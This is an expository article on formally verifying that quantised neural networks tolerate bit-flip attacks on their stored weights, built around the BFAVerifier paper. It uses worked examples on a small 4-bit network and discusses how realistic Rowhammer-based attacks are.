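# Proving that a neural network tolerates bit flips in its stored parameters

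## What happens when a stored weight is flipped, and what does a verifier check?

A neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers into another. For example, it can take the grey levels of an image's pixels and return a score for each digit from 0 to 9. Training sets the function's many constants, which are called weights and biases, or collectively parameters. After training, the parameters are stored as bits in the memory of the device that runs the network. An attacker who can disturb the memory chip may turn a 0 into a 1, or a 1 into a 0, without changing the network's input. This is a bit-flip attack, and sometimes a single flip is enough to change the network's answer.

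Researchers first proposed bit-flip attacks as a way to break cryptography and only later applied them to neural networks, according to *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). The paper introduces BFAVerifier, which it describes as the first tool that tries to prove that no bit-flip attack of a stated size can succeed against a given network. What such a proof must cover depends on how weights are stored as bits and how flipping a bit changes a weight.

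### From a weight to its bits

The networks are feedforward classifiers, with neurons arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies the previous layer's outputs by its weights, adds up the products and its bias, and applies a function such as ReLU to the result. ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves other numbers unchanged. The last layer has no ReLU, and its largest output determines the predicted class.

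Trained parameters usually come as 32-bit floating-point numbers. Quantisation replaces each of them by a short integer, which saves memory; Tesla's self-driving chip, for example, holds all its network weights as 8-bit integers. The number of bits per parameter is the bit-width, Q. In the symmetric scheme that BFAVerifier assumes, each layer has one step size:

$$\Delta = \frac{\text{largest absolute parameter in the layer}}{2^{Q-1}-1}$$

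The quantiser divides every parameter in the layer by Δ and rounds to the nearest integer. When the network runs, the device multiplies the stored integer by Δ to recover roughly the original value. With Q = 4 the stored integers lie between −7 and 7, and with Q = 8 between −127 and 127.

Memory holds these integers in two's complement, the usual binary format for numbers that may be negative. The bits $v_Q, v_{Q-1}, \dots, v_1$ stand for the integer

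$$-2^{Q-1}v_Q + \sum_{q=1}^{Q-1} 2^{q-1}v_q$$

(The preprint prints this sum with an upper limit of Q − 2, which omits one bit; its examples are correct only with the full sum.) The lower bits count for 1, 2, 4 and so on, as in ordinary binary. The top bit, the sign bit, counts for a negative number larger in magnitude than all the others combined.

How much a bit flip changes a parameter depends on which bit is flipped. The 8-bit pattern 01010101 stands for 64 + 16 + 4 + 1 = 85. Flipping the lowest bit changes the integer to 84, which would make little difference to most networks. Flipping the bit worth 64 changes it to 21. Flipping the sign bit gives 11010101, which stands for 85 − 128 = −43. Zhang and colleagues use this sign-bit flip in their opening example, where it makes a network misread a handwritten 8 as a 3.

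A larger bit-width $Q$ makes each step smaller but only slightly reduces the change caused by a sign-bit flip. That flip moves the parameter by $2^{Q-1}$ steps, which is 8/7 of the layer's largest parameter with 4 bits and 128/127 of it with 8 bits.

Quantisation limits the damage a bit flip can do. A 32-bit floating-point weight has an 8-bit exponent, and flipping the exponent's top bit can multiply the weight by $2^{128}$. Zhang and colleagues cite attacks on unquantised networks with success rates of nearly 99%, particularly when they target the exponent bits. Quantisation is therefore regarded as a partial defence. A very small network is enough to show why it is only partial.

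### One flip in a four-bit network

The running example in the BFAVerifier paper is a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and two outputs. All biases are 0 and the bit-width is 4. The hidden layer's largest absolute weight is 0.7, so its step size is 0.7/7 = 0.1. The output layer's largest absolute weight is 1, so its step size is 1/7.

| Weight | Trained value | Stored integer | Bits | Value in use |
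|---|---|---|---|---|
| input 1 to hidden 1 | −0.7 | −7 | 1001 | −0.7 |
| input 2 to hidden 1 | −0.3 | −3 | 1101 | −0.3 |
| input 1 to hidden 2 | 0.3 | 3 | 0011 | 0.3 |
| input 2 to hidden 2 | 0.7 | 7 | 0111 | 0.7 |
| hidden 1 to output 1 | −1 | −7 | 1001 | −1 |
| hidden 2 to output 1 | 0 | 0 | 0000 | 0 |
| hidden 1 to output 2 | 0.8 | 6 | 0110 | 0.857 |
| hidden 2 to output 2 | −0.2 | −1 | 1111 | −0.143 |

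(One line of the preprint gives the fourth weight as 0.5, but the paper's figure and all its results require 0.7.)

For the input (1, 1), the first hidden neuron computes −0.7 − 0.3 = −1, which ReLU turns into 0. The second computes 0.3 + 0.7 = 1, which ReLU leaves unchanged. The outputs are then 0 and −0.143, so the network predicts class 1 by a margin of 0.143.

Flipping the sign bit of the last weight in the table changes its pattern from 1111 to 0111, its integer from −1 to 7, and the value in use from −0.143 to 1. The outputs become 0 and 1, so the predicted class is now 2. Flipping any one of the other three bits is harmless on this input, because the integer becomes −5, −3 or −2, and a more negative weight widens class 1's lead.

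Checking all 32 single-bit flips in the eight weights by hand turns up only one other that changes the class for the input (1, 1). It flips the sign bit of the weight stored as 0000, which changes the stored value to −8 and lowers the first output to −1.143. Flips in the two weights that lead out of the first hidden neuron have no effect for this input, because that neuron's output is 0.

A defender has to worry about more than sign bits, as the biases show. The bias of the second output is also stored as 0000. Flipping its sign bit lowers the second output to −1.286, and the network still predicts class 1. Flipping the next bit, which is worth half as much, adds 4/7 and raises the second output to 0.429, which changes the prediction to class 2. Flipping the sign bit always moves a parameter furthest, but it may do so in a harmless direction, so a proof has to cover every bit the attacker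 might reach.

### Verification when the parameters stay fixed

Proofs about neural networks usually treat the parameters as fixed and establish what happens when the input varies.

*Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) describes verification as proving narrow properties of a network, because a broad claim such as "this network recognises cats correctly" can't be proved without a mathematical definition of a picture of a cat. Each property has a precondition, which picks out a set of inputs, and a postcondition, which states what the output must be like for every input in that set. One standard test case is ACAS Xu, a family of small networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. The network scores each possible manoeuvre and recommends the one with the lowest score. One property requires the score for doing nothing to stay below a fixed threshold when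 an intruding aircraft is far away and slow.

Robustness is by far the most studied property. The precondition is that the input lies in a region around one chosen input, often all images in which no pixel differs from the original by more than some radius r. The postcondition is that the predicted class stays the same. Even for small pictures, the region contains too many images to test them all. A handwritten digit in the MNIST dataset has 784 pixels, and if each may change by at most one grey level, the region holds up to $3^{784}$ images, a number with 375 digits.

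A verifier checks the whole region at once. In the four-bit network, if both inputs vary by up to 0.5 around (1, 1), each lies between 0.5 and 1.5. The first hidden neuron's sum then lies between −1.5 and −0.5, so ReLU always turns it into 0. The second neuron's sum lies between 0.5 and 1.5. The first output is therefore always 0, and the second always lies between −0.214 and −0.071. This arithmetic proves that class 1 wins everywhere in the region, so the verifier returns "proved".

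With a radius of 1.2, the answer changes because the region now includes the input (−0.2, −0.2), for which the network outputs −0.2 and 0.171 and therefore picks class 2. This input is a counterexample because it satisfies the precondition but breaks the postcondition. Anyone can check it by running the network once, so it is much easier to trust than a proof.

The third possible answer is "unknown", which means the verifier found neither a proof nor a counterexample. This can happen because bounds like those above, though quick to compute, treat each neuron separately and ignore how neurons depend on one another. Suppose two neurons always have the same output, somewhere between 0 and 1, and a third neuron subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but the bounds only place it between −1 and 1. In a deep network this imprecision accumulates, and the computed range of outputs may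 include a wrong class that no real input produces.

### Sound and complete

A verifier is sound if it never answers "proved" when the property is false. It is complete if, given enough time, it always ends with either "proved" or a counterexample. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) defines completeness slightly differently, requiring the verifier to answer "true" whenever the property is true. A program that always answered "true" would meet this requirement, so completeness in this sense is of little use without soundness.

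*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes competing verifiers that differ in soundness and completeness. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal baseline, first searches for a counterexample and then computes bounds. It is incomplete because it returns "unknown" when neither step gives an answer, but nothing in that procedure makes its proofs untrustworthy. SobolBox samples many inputs, searches for the extreme outputs, and may report that a property holds if the outputs it has found are well away from violating it. Its developer correctly calls such answers high-confidence but unsound, because an input that the search missed could still violate the property.

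The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines bounds with a method that splits a hard problem into smaller pieces until the bounds are tight enough on each. Splitting is a common way to make a verifier complete, but a complete verifier is only guaranteed to reach an answer if it has enough time. On six image classifiers trained to be provably robust, α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 tasks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per task. On the worst of the six, it failed to finish about one task in seven.

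The competition's scoring suggests how seriously the field takes soundness. A correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, "unknown" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150 points. When two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must produce a counterexample that works. Verifiers have bugs, so the organisers also include problems designed to expose them. Some have counterexamples that standard search methods are unlikely to find, and others encode logical formulas whose correct answers the designer knows in advance.

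Most verifiers reason about an ideal network that computes with exact real numbers, but the device rounds at every step, so a property can hold for the ideal network and fail on the device. Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2021), in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks*, therefore insist that a property belongs to a network together with a particular arithmetic. Szász and colleagues raise the same objection to the word "sound", because the verifiers described that way are sound only for the exact model.

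This matters particularly for quantised networks, because the term covers two designs. Henzinger and colleagues study networks whose parameters and intermediate results are all short integers, so rounding happens throughout the calculation. In the networks that BFAVerifier handles, only the stored parameters are integers, and the device converts them back to floating point for the rest of the calculation. A proof for this second design does not necessarily hold on a chip that also uses integers for intermediate results.

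A counterexample that barely violates a property in one program may satisfy it in another that adds the same numbers in a different order. The 2026 competition therefore counts a counterexample against another tool's proof only if it violates the property in a fixed reference program, with no tolerance. If it misses there by no more than 0.0001, the tool that found it still gets full points, but the other tool's proof stands.

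All of this concerns inputs that change while the parameters stay fixed. Zhang and colleagues treat it as the special case of their problem in which the attacker flips no bits. In the four-bit network, for example, the answer on (1, 1) survives any change of less than 1 in each input, because both inputs remain positive and the bounds work out as before. An ordinary verifier would correctly report the network as robust over that whole region. But after one flip of the sign bit in the last weight, the first output is still 0 and the second is positive for every input in the region, so the network gives the wrong class on all of them.

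## What exactly is claimed when a network is said to tolerate n flips per attack?

A claim about bit flips has to hold for every attack as well as every input, so it needs an exact list of the attacks. Zhang and colleagues define it with two numbers.

### The attack vector

The parameter budget, m, is the largest number of parameters that one attack may change. The bit budget, n, is the largest number of bits that the attack may flip within each of those parameters, so n can't exceed the bit-width Q. An (m, n)-attack vector is one concrete choice within these limits:

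$$\rho = \{(\alpha_1, P_1), \dots, (\alpha_k, P_k)\}, \qquad k \le m, \quad |P_i| \le n$$

Each α is a weight or a bias, and each P is the set of bit positions the attacker flips in that α, counted from the lowest bit. N is the original network, and $N^\rho$ is the network after the attack.

The paper gives an example with m = n = 2 on the four-bit network. The attack flips bits 2 and 4 of the weight from input 1 to hidden neuron 1, which changes the pattern from 1001 to 0011 and the value in use from −0.7 to 0.3. It also flips bit 3 of the weight from input 2 to the same neuron, which changes the pattern from 1101 to 1001 and the value in use from −0.3 to −0.7.

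An attack vector records only which bits differ, not how they were flipped, so a proof that covers a malicious flip also covers a hardware fault that flips the same bit. The claim is limited to weights and biases, so it doesn't cover flips in other values that a device keeps in memory, such as the outputs that one layer passes to the next or a layer's step size Δ.

### For every attack and every input

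Let φ be the precondition on the input and ψ the postcondition on the output. The network is tolerant, for budgets m and n, if

$$\text{for every } (m,n)\text{-attack vector } \rho \text{ and every input } x: \quad \varphi(x) \Rightarrow \psi(N^\rho(x))$$

In words, whichever attack within the budgets takes place, and whichever input in the region arrives, the attacked network's output still meets the condition. For an image classifier, the condition is usually that a fixed class g has the largest output. (If two classes tie, BFAVerifier counts the lower-numbered one as the winner.)

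The two-weight attack above shows why a claim about one input isn't enough. On the input (1, 1), the first hidden neuron now computes 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, which ReLU turns into 0, just as before the attack. The outputs don't change, so testing the attack only on this input would reveal no harm. But the region of radius 0.5 around (1, 1) also contains (1.5, 0.5). There the neuron computes 0.45 − 0.35 = 0.1, the outputs become −0.1 and −0.029, and the network picks class 2 instead of class 1. The attack vector and this input are together a counterexample for m = n = 2 on that region.

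The claim covers every combination of allowed flips and inputs, so the order in which they occur doesn't matter. The attacker may flip a bit and wait for an unlucky input, or see the input first and choose the flip to suit it. A proof also holds regardless of what the attacker knows, whether they have a full copy of the network or flip bits blindly.

### Every parameter is vulnerable, but only one at a time

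Most published attacks target only weights, but Zhang and colleagues treat every weight and bias as vulnerable, which increases the number of attacks that the proof must rule out. They also assume that each attack changes only one parameter (m = 1), which keeps each attack small. Whether this second assumption is realistic depends on the memory hardware.

With m = 1, the claim splits into one claim per parameter, and the network is tolerant only if all of them are true. The four-bit network has 8 weights and 4 biases of 4 bits each, so 48 single flips are possible. On the input (1, 1), five of them change the class. Three were already found, one in each of two weights and one in the second output's bias. The other two flip the sign bit of the first output's bias and the bit worth 2 in the second output's bias.

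Flipping the lowest bit of the second output's bias produces an exact tie, which class 1 wins. So 43 of the 48 flips do no harm, and 8 of the 12 parameters are safe whichever of their bits the attacker flips. The network still isn't tolerant, even on this one input, because the attacker needs only one harmful flip.

If a verifier shows that 99.99% of a network's 100,000 parameters are safe, ten remain unproven. If a flip in any of those ten is harmful, the claim is false for the whole network.

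### Two readings of "up to n flips"

"Tolerates up to two flips" could mean two flips within one parameter or two flips anywhere in memory. Zhang and colleagues mean the first. The two readings are equivalent when n = 1, but for larger n the second is a much stronger claim.

A parameter with Q bits has $\binom{Q}{i}$ different sets of i bits to flip. If the network has K parameters and an attack may change one of them, the number of possible attacks is

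$$K \cdot \sum_{i=1}^{n} \binom{Q}{i}$$

With 8 bits the sum is 8 for n = 1. It is 8 + 28 = 36 for n = 2, and 8 + 28 + 56 + 70 = 162 for n = 4. The attacks therefore number 8K, 36K and 162K. If the flips may fall anywhere, the attacker chooses from all 8K bits at once, and the count grows far faster. For a network with 100,000 parameters of 8 bits each, the numbers are:

| Flips allowed | All within one parameter | Anywhere in memory |
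|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800,000 | 800,000 |
| up to 2 | 3.6 million | about 3.2 × 10¹¹ |
| up to 4 | 16.2 million | about 1.7 × 10²² |

Among all the ways to flip exactly two bits in this network, only about one in 114,000 puts both flips in the same parameter. Two random flips would almost certainly land in different parameters, a case that a proof for m = 1 and n = 2 doesn't cover.

The definition can express a claim about two flips anywhere, but only by asking for more than that. Setting m = n = 2 covers every pair of flips, wherever they fall. It also covers attacks with three or four flips, up to two in each of two parameters. The number of attacks that change exactly two parameters in this way is

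$$\binom{K}{2} \cdot 36^2$$

or about 6.5 × 10¹² for the same network.

Other research limits bit flips differently. *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness* (Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues, 2021) considers an attacker who may flip a fixed number of bits across the whole network, but at most one in each weight. In the notation used here, n = 1 and m is large, with experiments going up to 320 flips. The paper allows only one flip per weight because this simplifies a step in its search for damaging flips.

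Some work does not limit the number of flips. *SANAI* (2026), which proposes a way to protect stored weights, models memory in which each bit flips independently with some probability p. W weights of b bits each then have W·b·p flips on average. For 100,000 weights of 8 bits and p = 1%, a rate at which Stutz and colleagues also test networks, that is about 8,000 flips. A proof for one parameter does not cover memory in that condition. Conversely, a network that performs well under thousands of random flips may still have a single bit whose flip changes its answer on a particular input.

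### How the bit-width changes the meaning of n

The same n is a much stronger claim for a 4-bit network than for an 8-bit one. The last weight of the four-bit network is −1 in memory, with the pattern 1111. These are the integers an attacker can turn it into:

| Number of bits flipped | Possible new integers |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7, −5, −3, −2 |
| 2 | 3, 5, 6, −7, −6, −4 |
| 3 | −8, 4, 2, 1 |
| 4 | 0 |

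Together these are the 15 integers other than −1 that 4 bits can represent. At Q = 4 and n = 4, the attacker may therefore overwrite any one parameter with any 4-bit value, including −8, which the quantiser never produces. With 8-bit parameters, n = 4 covers only 162 of the 255 possible changes to a parameter, and covering them all would require n = 8.

The number of flips is also a poor guide to how far a parameter moves. In an 8-bit parameter, one flip can move the stored integer by up to 128, two flips by up to 192, four by up to 240 and all eight by up to 255. So n = 1 already allows about half of the largest possible change, and each further flip adds less than the one before.

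### What one budget implies about another

A proof for n = 4 also covers n = 1 and n = 2, because the larger budget allows every attack that the smaller ones do. The same is true of m and of the input region, so a proof for all images within 4 grey levels of a picture covers all those within 2. Conversely, one harmful flip on one image refutes the claim for every larger budget and for every region that contains the image.

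Tolerating two flips in one parameter does not imply tolerating one flip in each of two parameters, and the reverse does not hold either. Suppose, for example, that a single neuron multiplies each of two inputs by a 4-bit weight and adds the results, with no bias and no ReLU. Both weights are 7 in memory (0111), both inputs are 1, and the property is that the sum stays positive. Measured in steps of Δ, the sum is 14. At worst, two flips in one weight turn 0111 into 1011, which is −5, and the sum is then −5 + 7 = 2. The neuron therefore tolerates any two flips in a single weight. But if the attacker flips the sign bit of each weight, both become −1 and the sum is −2.

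Now suppose the second input is 0, so the second weight no longer affects the sum, and the sum only has to stay above −3. One flip can lower the first weight to −1 at worst, so the neuron tolerates one flip in each weight. Two flips in the first weight can lower it to −5, which breaks the property.

For the same reason, a proof for m = 1 and n = 4 doesn't cover even the smallest attack that touches two parameters.

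### What counts as one attack

The phrase "per attack" can mislead, because the effects of a flip may outlast the attack that caused it. *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) notes that a device typically loads a network's weights into memory only once for a given application. Its experiments therefore keep the same weight faults in place while the network processes a whole set of test images.

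Suppose an attacker flips the sign bit of one weight in the two-weight neuron, with both inputs at 1. The sum drops from 14 to 6, which is still positive, and nobody notices. A week later the attacker flips the sign bit of the other weight, and the sum drops to −2. Each attack changed one bit of one parameter, but the network now differs from the original in two parameters, so a proof for m = 1 doesn't cover it.

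The attack vector is therefore best read as the total difference between the parameters in memory and the parameters that the verifier checked, at the moment the network runs. Flips left over from earlier attacks count towards the budgets until someone restores the original values. If they fall in different parameters, they use up m, and if they fall in different bits of the same parameter, they use up n. (Flipping the same bit twice restores it and uses up nothing.)

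A flip in a parameter that the network uses many times still counts as a change to one parameter, because memory holds the parameter once. For example, a convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across an image and applies the same weights at each position. Zhang and colleagues describe a 2 × 2 filter on a 3 × 3 grid of values. If the filter moves one place at a time, it fits in four positions, so writing the layer out as an ordinary layer makes each filter weight appear four times. A flip in one filter weight changes all four appearances in the same way. K also counts stored parameters, however often the network uses each of them.

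This way of counting assumes that the device keeps a single copy. If it kept four copies in different places, a flip would change only one of them, and the verifier would have to check a different set of attacked networks.

### The case with no flips

When m = n = 0, the only attack vector is the empty one, which leaves the network unchanged, so the definition reduces to ordinary verification.

A budget of n flips also includes the attack that flips nothing, although the counts above leave it out. A network that already misbehaves somewhere in a region therefore can't be tolerant on that region. Zhang and colleagues test only regions on which the network passes without any flips, so every failure they find is due to flips.

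The radius r is set separately from the budgets. When r = 0 and m = 1, there is one input and a finite number of altered networks. For the network with 100,000 parameters and n = 2, someone could in principle run all 3.6 million altered networks on that input and check the outputs. When r is larger, checking each altered network is an ordinary verification problem over a whole region of inputs.

### Tolerance of what?

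The output condition can be something other than a single winning class. It could forbid the network from classifying an image of an 8 as a 3, while allowing other mistakes, or require that one output stay below a threshold. Zhang and colleagues say that their definition also covers fairness properties and the absence of backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a network misbehave.

A network can tolerate flips for one property but not another. On the input (1, 1), the four-bit network doesn't tolerate single flips if the property is that class 1 wins, but it does if the property is that its second output never exceeds 1.

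The input region can also describe a situation instead of surrounding a particular example, as in the preconditions for the ACAS Xu aircraft networks. One property requires the network to advise a strong right turn whenever an intruding aircraft is near and approaching from the left. Zhang and colleagues checked 45 such networks against 10 properties without any flips, then used the 55 network-property pairs for which they could prove the property as test cases for flips.

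Proving tolerance on a set of regions doesn't show that a network is accurate. For the handwritten digits, the experiments use 20 randomly chosen images per network, with r = 0, 2 and 4 around each. A proof on those 60 regions covers no image outside them. It also doesn't show that the network classifies the 20 images correctly, because BFAVerifier sets g to the network's own answer on the central image. The smallest 4-bit digit network is right on only 81% of images, and a proof that flips can't change its answer on an image is equally valid when that answer is wrong. A network that answered 8 to every image by a wide enough margin would be tolerant everywhere.

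Stutz and colleagues measure the share of test images that a network gets wrong after an attack, which is closer to everyday performance. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, their training method reduced this error from above 90% to 26.22% for attacks of up to 320 flips. Because this is an average, it can look acceptable even though the attack succeeds on about a quarter of the images. Tolerance must hold without exception within a region, but it doesn't cover the rest of the test set.

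A probabilistic definition allows exceptions among the faults as well as among the inputs. In *The Probabilistic Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in the Continuous Limit* (2019), a network is (ε, δ)-fault tolerant if the extra loss caused by faults reaches ε with probability at most δ, over random inputs and faults. This suits accidental faults but can miss a deliberate attack. Suppose only one of the 3.6 million attacks in the earlier example causes a large loss, and it does so on every input. If one of these attacks occurred at random, the network would meet the definition for a δ of one in a million, but an attacker who knew the harmful flips and could make them would succeed every time.

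## Is it realistic to assume that an attack changes only one parameter?

Zhang and colleagues assume m = 1 in proofs designed for Rowhammer attacks, and they exclude attackers who can write to memory directly. In a Rowhammer attack, a program with no access to the network's memory reads its own memory so often that charge leaks from cells in nearby rows, and some of the bits there flip. The attacker can't fully control how many bits flip or where, because that depends on which cells are weak.

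### The case for one parameter

Zhang and colleagues argue that known tools, such as DeepHammer, typically flip a single bit, and that flipping several takes a very long time and seldom works. They add that one flip is often enough, since a published attack on quantised networks needed to flip one critical bit on average.

Early measurements on graphics cards were consistent with this. *GPUHammer* (2025) tested four memory banks on each of three NVIDIA cards, for 30 hours per bank, with error correction switched off. It found eight flips on the RTX A6000, each in a different row, and none on the A100 or the RTX 3080.

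The difficulty of flipping several chosen bits depends on the memory. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues, 2026) models memory in which one bit in every 100 million can flip, and an attacker who has examined 1 GiB of it. This attacker has a 0.26% chance of being able to flip one particular bit. The chance of being able to flip all of 28 particular bits, the average number that one earlier attack needed on a small image classifier, is about 2 × 10⁻¹¹³.

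Real memory is usually weaker than that. Abumandour and colleagues cite tests of 40 modules of DDR4, a common type of main memory, in which between 0.11 and 2,065 of every million bits flipped, with a median of 33. Their formula gives an attacker about a 0.02% chance of hitting two chosen bits on different memory pages at the lowest of these rates, and about a 97% chance at the median. The formula overstates the attacker's chances, because it assumes that the attacker can place the network's data on any suitable page. Even so, it suggests that hitting two chosen bits is difficult only on good memory modules.

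The claim that DeepHammer makes "a single flip" is also open to question. Abumandour and colleagues describe the attack as flipping a series of bits, one on each memory page. The claim may therefore be true of each page but not of the whole attack, and flips on different pages change different parameters.

The argument that one flip is often enough is a good reason to check single flips first, but it doesn't show that attackers will stop at one. The networks that were broken by a single flip had not been proven to tolerate one. If a defender proves that no single flip can succeed, an attacker who can make two has good reason to try two.

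The number of flips needed also depends on the goal. One flip may change the answer on one input, but destroying a quantised network's overall accuracy usually takes more. When Abumandour and colleagues ran an older attack with full access to the weights and no restriction on which bits could be flipped, it took between 6 and 19 flips to reduce four image and speech classifiers to chance accuracy.

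### How many bits can flip in current memory

The number of flips measured on graphics cards rose sharply in 2026. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested four NVIDIA cards with error correction off, again using four banks per card, and found between 18,192 and 94,389 distinct flips per card. On the RTX A6000, the older method produced 22 flips in their tests and theirs produced 57,247. On the weakest card, the A5000, flips appeared about once per second, so producing many of them no longer takes long, at least on that card.

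The table converts these results to a common scale. The last column gives the average number of flippable bits in the memory occupied by 100,000 parameters of 8 bits each.

| Memory | Flippable bits per million | Flippable bits under 100,000 parameters |
|---|---|---|
| RTX A6000, method of 2025 | 0.002 | 0.0015 |
| RTX A4000, method of 2026 | 8 | 7 |
| RTX A6000, method of 2026 | 13 | 11 |
| RTX A5000, method of 2026 | 44 | 35 |
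| DDR4, least vulnerable of 40 modules | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| DDR4, median module | 33 | 26 |
| DDR4, most vulnerable module | 2,065 | about 1,650 |

These figures overstate how many bits a single attack would flip. The graphics-card counts include every cell that flipped at some point during a day of testing on each bank. Weak cells also tend to flip in only one direction, so at any moment perhaps half of them already hold the value they would flip to. But even if the counts were much lower, the memory storing a network of this size would usually contain several flippable bits, both on the 2026 graphics cards and on the median DDR4 module. Lin and colleagues note that recent attacks have also flipped bits in DDR5, the successor to DDR4.

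The flips are sparse. Lin and colleagues found an average of 0.15 to 0.76 per row, depending on the card. Among roughly 188,600 flips on the four cards, they found only 387 pairs and 2 triples within the same 16-byte block, which holds sixteen 8-bit parameters. If the two flips in a pair land at random within the block, they hit the same parameter about 5.5% of the time, or in about 21 of the 387 pairs.

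On real hardware, as in the earlier count of possible attacks, two flips rarely fall in the same parameter. This limits how well the BFAVerifier experiments represent real attacks, because they allow up to four flips but only within one parameter.

Error correction changes which flips matter. The cards tested by Lin and colleagues can correct one flipped bit in each 16-byte block and detect two. With correction switched on, a lone flip never reaches the network, so a proof for m = n = 1 covers a case the hardware already repairs. The remaining errors involve several bits. On the A6000 with correction on, Lin and colleagues recorded 94 errors that the card detected but couldn't repair. Each involved 2 to 13 changed bits, because the failed repair often altered further bits. Such a detected error also shuts down every program on the card. In one further case, the card treated three flipped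 bits as a single error and changed a fourth bit without reporting a fault.

### Poor aim can mean more changed parameters

Zhang and colleagues expect few changes because the attacker has limited control. But an attacker who can't aim well may also change parameters by accident.

A standard page of main memory holds 4,096 bytes, or 4,096 8-bit parameters. On the median DDR4 module, a page has an average of about one flippable bit. An attacker who finds a page where the desired bit can flip will therefore often find another flippable bit there. If both flip, two parameters change, even if the attacker meant to change only one.

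Abumandour and colleagues built an attack that tolerates such imprecision. Their attacker runs an ordinary program on the same machine and knows the network's architecture but none of its parameter values. They tested the attack on a desktop computer with up-to-date software and built-in protection against Rowhammer. The most limited version flipped an average of 1.3 to 19.2 bits each time the victim program loaded its network, depending on the network. In the most extensive version, the average reached 449.

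The flips were somewhat clustered, which the averages don't show. For the smallest image classifier, the limited version produced an average of 1.4 flips per load, but fewer than half of the loads received any, so those that did averaged about three or more. A model that allows only one changed parameter would describe many of the failed attempts on this network but few of the successful ones.

### Attackers who can write to memory

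An attacker with direct access to memory doesn't have this difficulty hitting a chosen target. *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv, 2026) assumes an attacker who can change the stored parameters at will, for instance through malicious software with high privileges or compromised firmware. This attacker has no training data and, in the strictest version, never runs the network.

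In their most striking result, flipping two sign bits reduced the accuracy of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, a language model, from 78% to 0%. The model sends each piece of text through only a few of its many sub-networks, called experts, and the two bits were in different experts. Accuracy fell to zero even though most experts are idle at any given moment, which might be expected to limit the damage. Two sign flips also cut the accuracy of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, by 99.8%.

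Both attacks change two parameters, so a proof for m = 1 wouldn't cover them. But they aren't direct evidence against Zhang and colleagues' assumption, which concerns a different attacker. Galil and colleagues themselves say that Rowhammer typically causes only sporadic flips, which makes large coordinated changes infeasible. But two flips are hardly a large coordinated change, and the measurements from 2026 make the claim that flips are sporadic seem less reassuring.

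Galil and colleagues find that even 100,000 random sign flips often leave a floating-point network's accuracy intact. They work mainly with floating-point formats, so the result also doesn't carry over directly to quantised networks. Flipping the sign bit of a floating-point weight w turns it into −w, which barely changes a small weight. In two's complement, the same flip moves every 8-bit parameter by 128 steps, however small it was.

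### What the model leaves out even when only one bit flips

Even a single flip can fall outside the attack vector, which contains only weights and biases of Q bits each.

A single bit flip can change many parameters if it hits the step size Δ, which all the parameters in a layer share. In a layer that connects 784 pixels to 100 neurons, 78,500 weights and biases depend on Δ.

Suppose the device running the four-bit network from the earlier sections stores the output layer's step size, Δ = 1/7, as a floating-point number, and an attacker flips its sign bit. All the weights in that layer then change sign. On the input (1, 1), the outputs change from 0 and −0.143 to 0 and 0.143, and the network picks class 2 instead of class 1. To make the same change through the weights, the attacker would have to flip two or three bits in each of three weights, so this single flip has the effect of an attack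 with m = 3 and n = 3.

Other errors in the same Δ would be harmless as long as it stays positive, because both outputs would grow or shrink by the same factor and the larger one would stay larger. An extreme change could still exceed the range of numbers that the device can represent. In an earlier layer, even an error that leaves Δ positive can matter, because the biases of later layers don't scale with it.

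Biases are a more practical problem. Zhang and colleagues assume that the device stores them in Q bits, like the weights. Abumandour and colleagues report that common software for quantised networks keeps biases at higher precision, often as 32-bit integers, and that language models do the same with the weights of their normalisation layers, which rescale values between other layers. Flipping one of the highest bits of a 32-bit integer changes it by over a billion steps, while a flip in an 8-bit integer changes it by at most 128. The steps of a bias are usually smaller than those of a weight, but not by nearly enough to compensate.

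Abumandour and colleagues flipped random bits in six image and speech classifiers and recorded the squared change in the network's output scores. This change was between 65 and 12,000 times as large for a flip in a typical group of 32-bit biases as for a flip in a typical group of 8-bit weights. Random flips seldom hit these biases because they make up a small part of the network, but a proof still has to cover them. A proof that treats them as 8-bit integers does not cover flips in their upper 24 bits. A verifier could in principle give each parameter its own bit-width, but it would then have to cover much larger changes.

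A flip can also change an activation, a value that a neuron passes to the next layer. Zhang and colleagues mention such attacks but don't model them. In the four-bit network, the second hidden neuron outputs 1 for the input (1, 1). If that value is stored in floating point and its sign bit flips, the outputs again become 0 and 0.143, and the class changes. Unlike a damaged weight, a damaged activation lasts only until the network recomputes it for the next input.

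Finally, a bit can flip in the program that runs the network. In *ObfusBFA*, Yan, Qiu and Zhang (2025) tested a compiled mathematics library that neural networks use for their basic calculations. It contains 154,554 conditional jumps, which are instructions that choose what the program does next. They reversed these jumps one at a time while ResNet-50 classified images. Accuracy fell in 85 cases, and the program crashed or ran out of time in another 148.

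Only about one jump in 1,800 therefore damaged accuracy without stopping the program, but one flipped bit in a shared library can affect every network that uses it. A proof about parameters doesn't cover such flips, because it assumes the device carries out the intended calculation.

### Why floating-point networks are a separate case

The format of 32-bit floating-point numbers explains why one exponent flip can do so much more damage than any flip in a quantised weight. Each number consists of a sign bit s, an 8-bit exponent e and a 23-bit fraction f, and for ordinary numbers its value is

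$$(-1)^s \times 2^{e-127} \times \left(1 + \frac{f}{2^{23}}\right)$$

A weight of 0.078125 is 1.25 × 2⁻⁴, so its exponent is stored as 123, or 01111011 in binary. Flipping the first bit adds 128, so the stored exponent becomes 251 and the weight becomes 1.25 × 2¹²⁴, or about 2.7 × 10³⁷.

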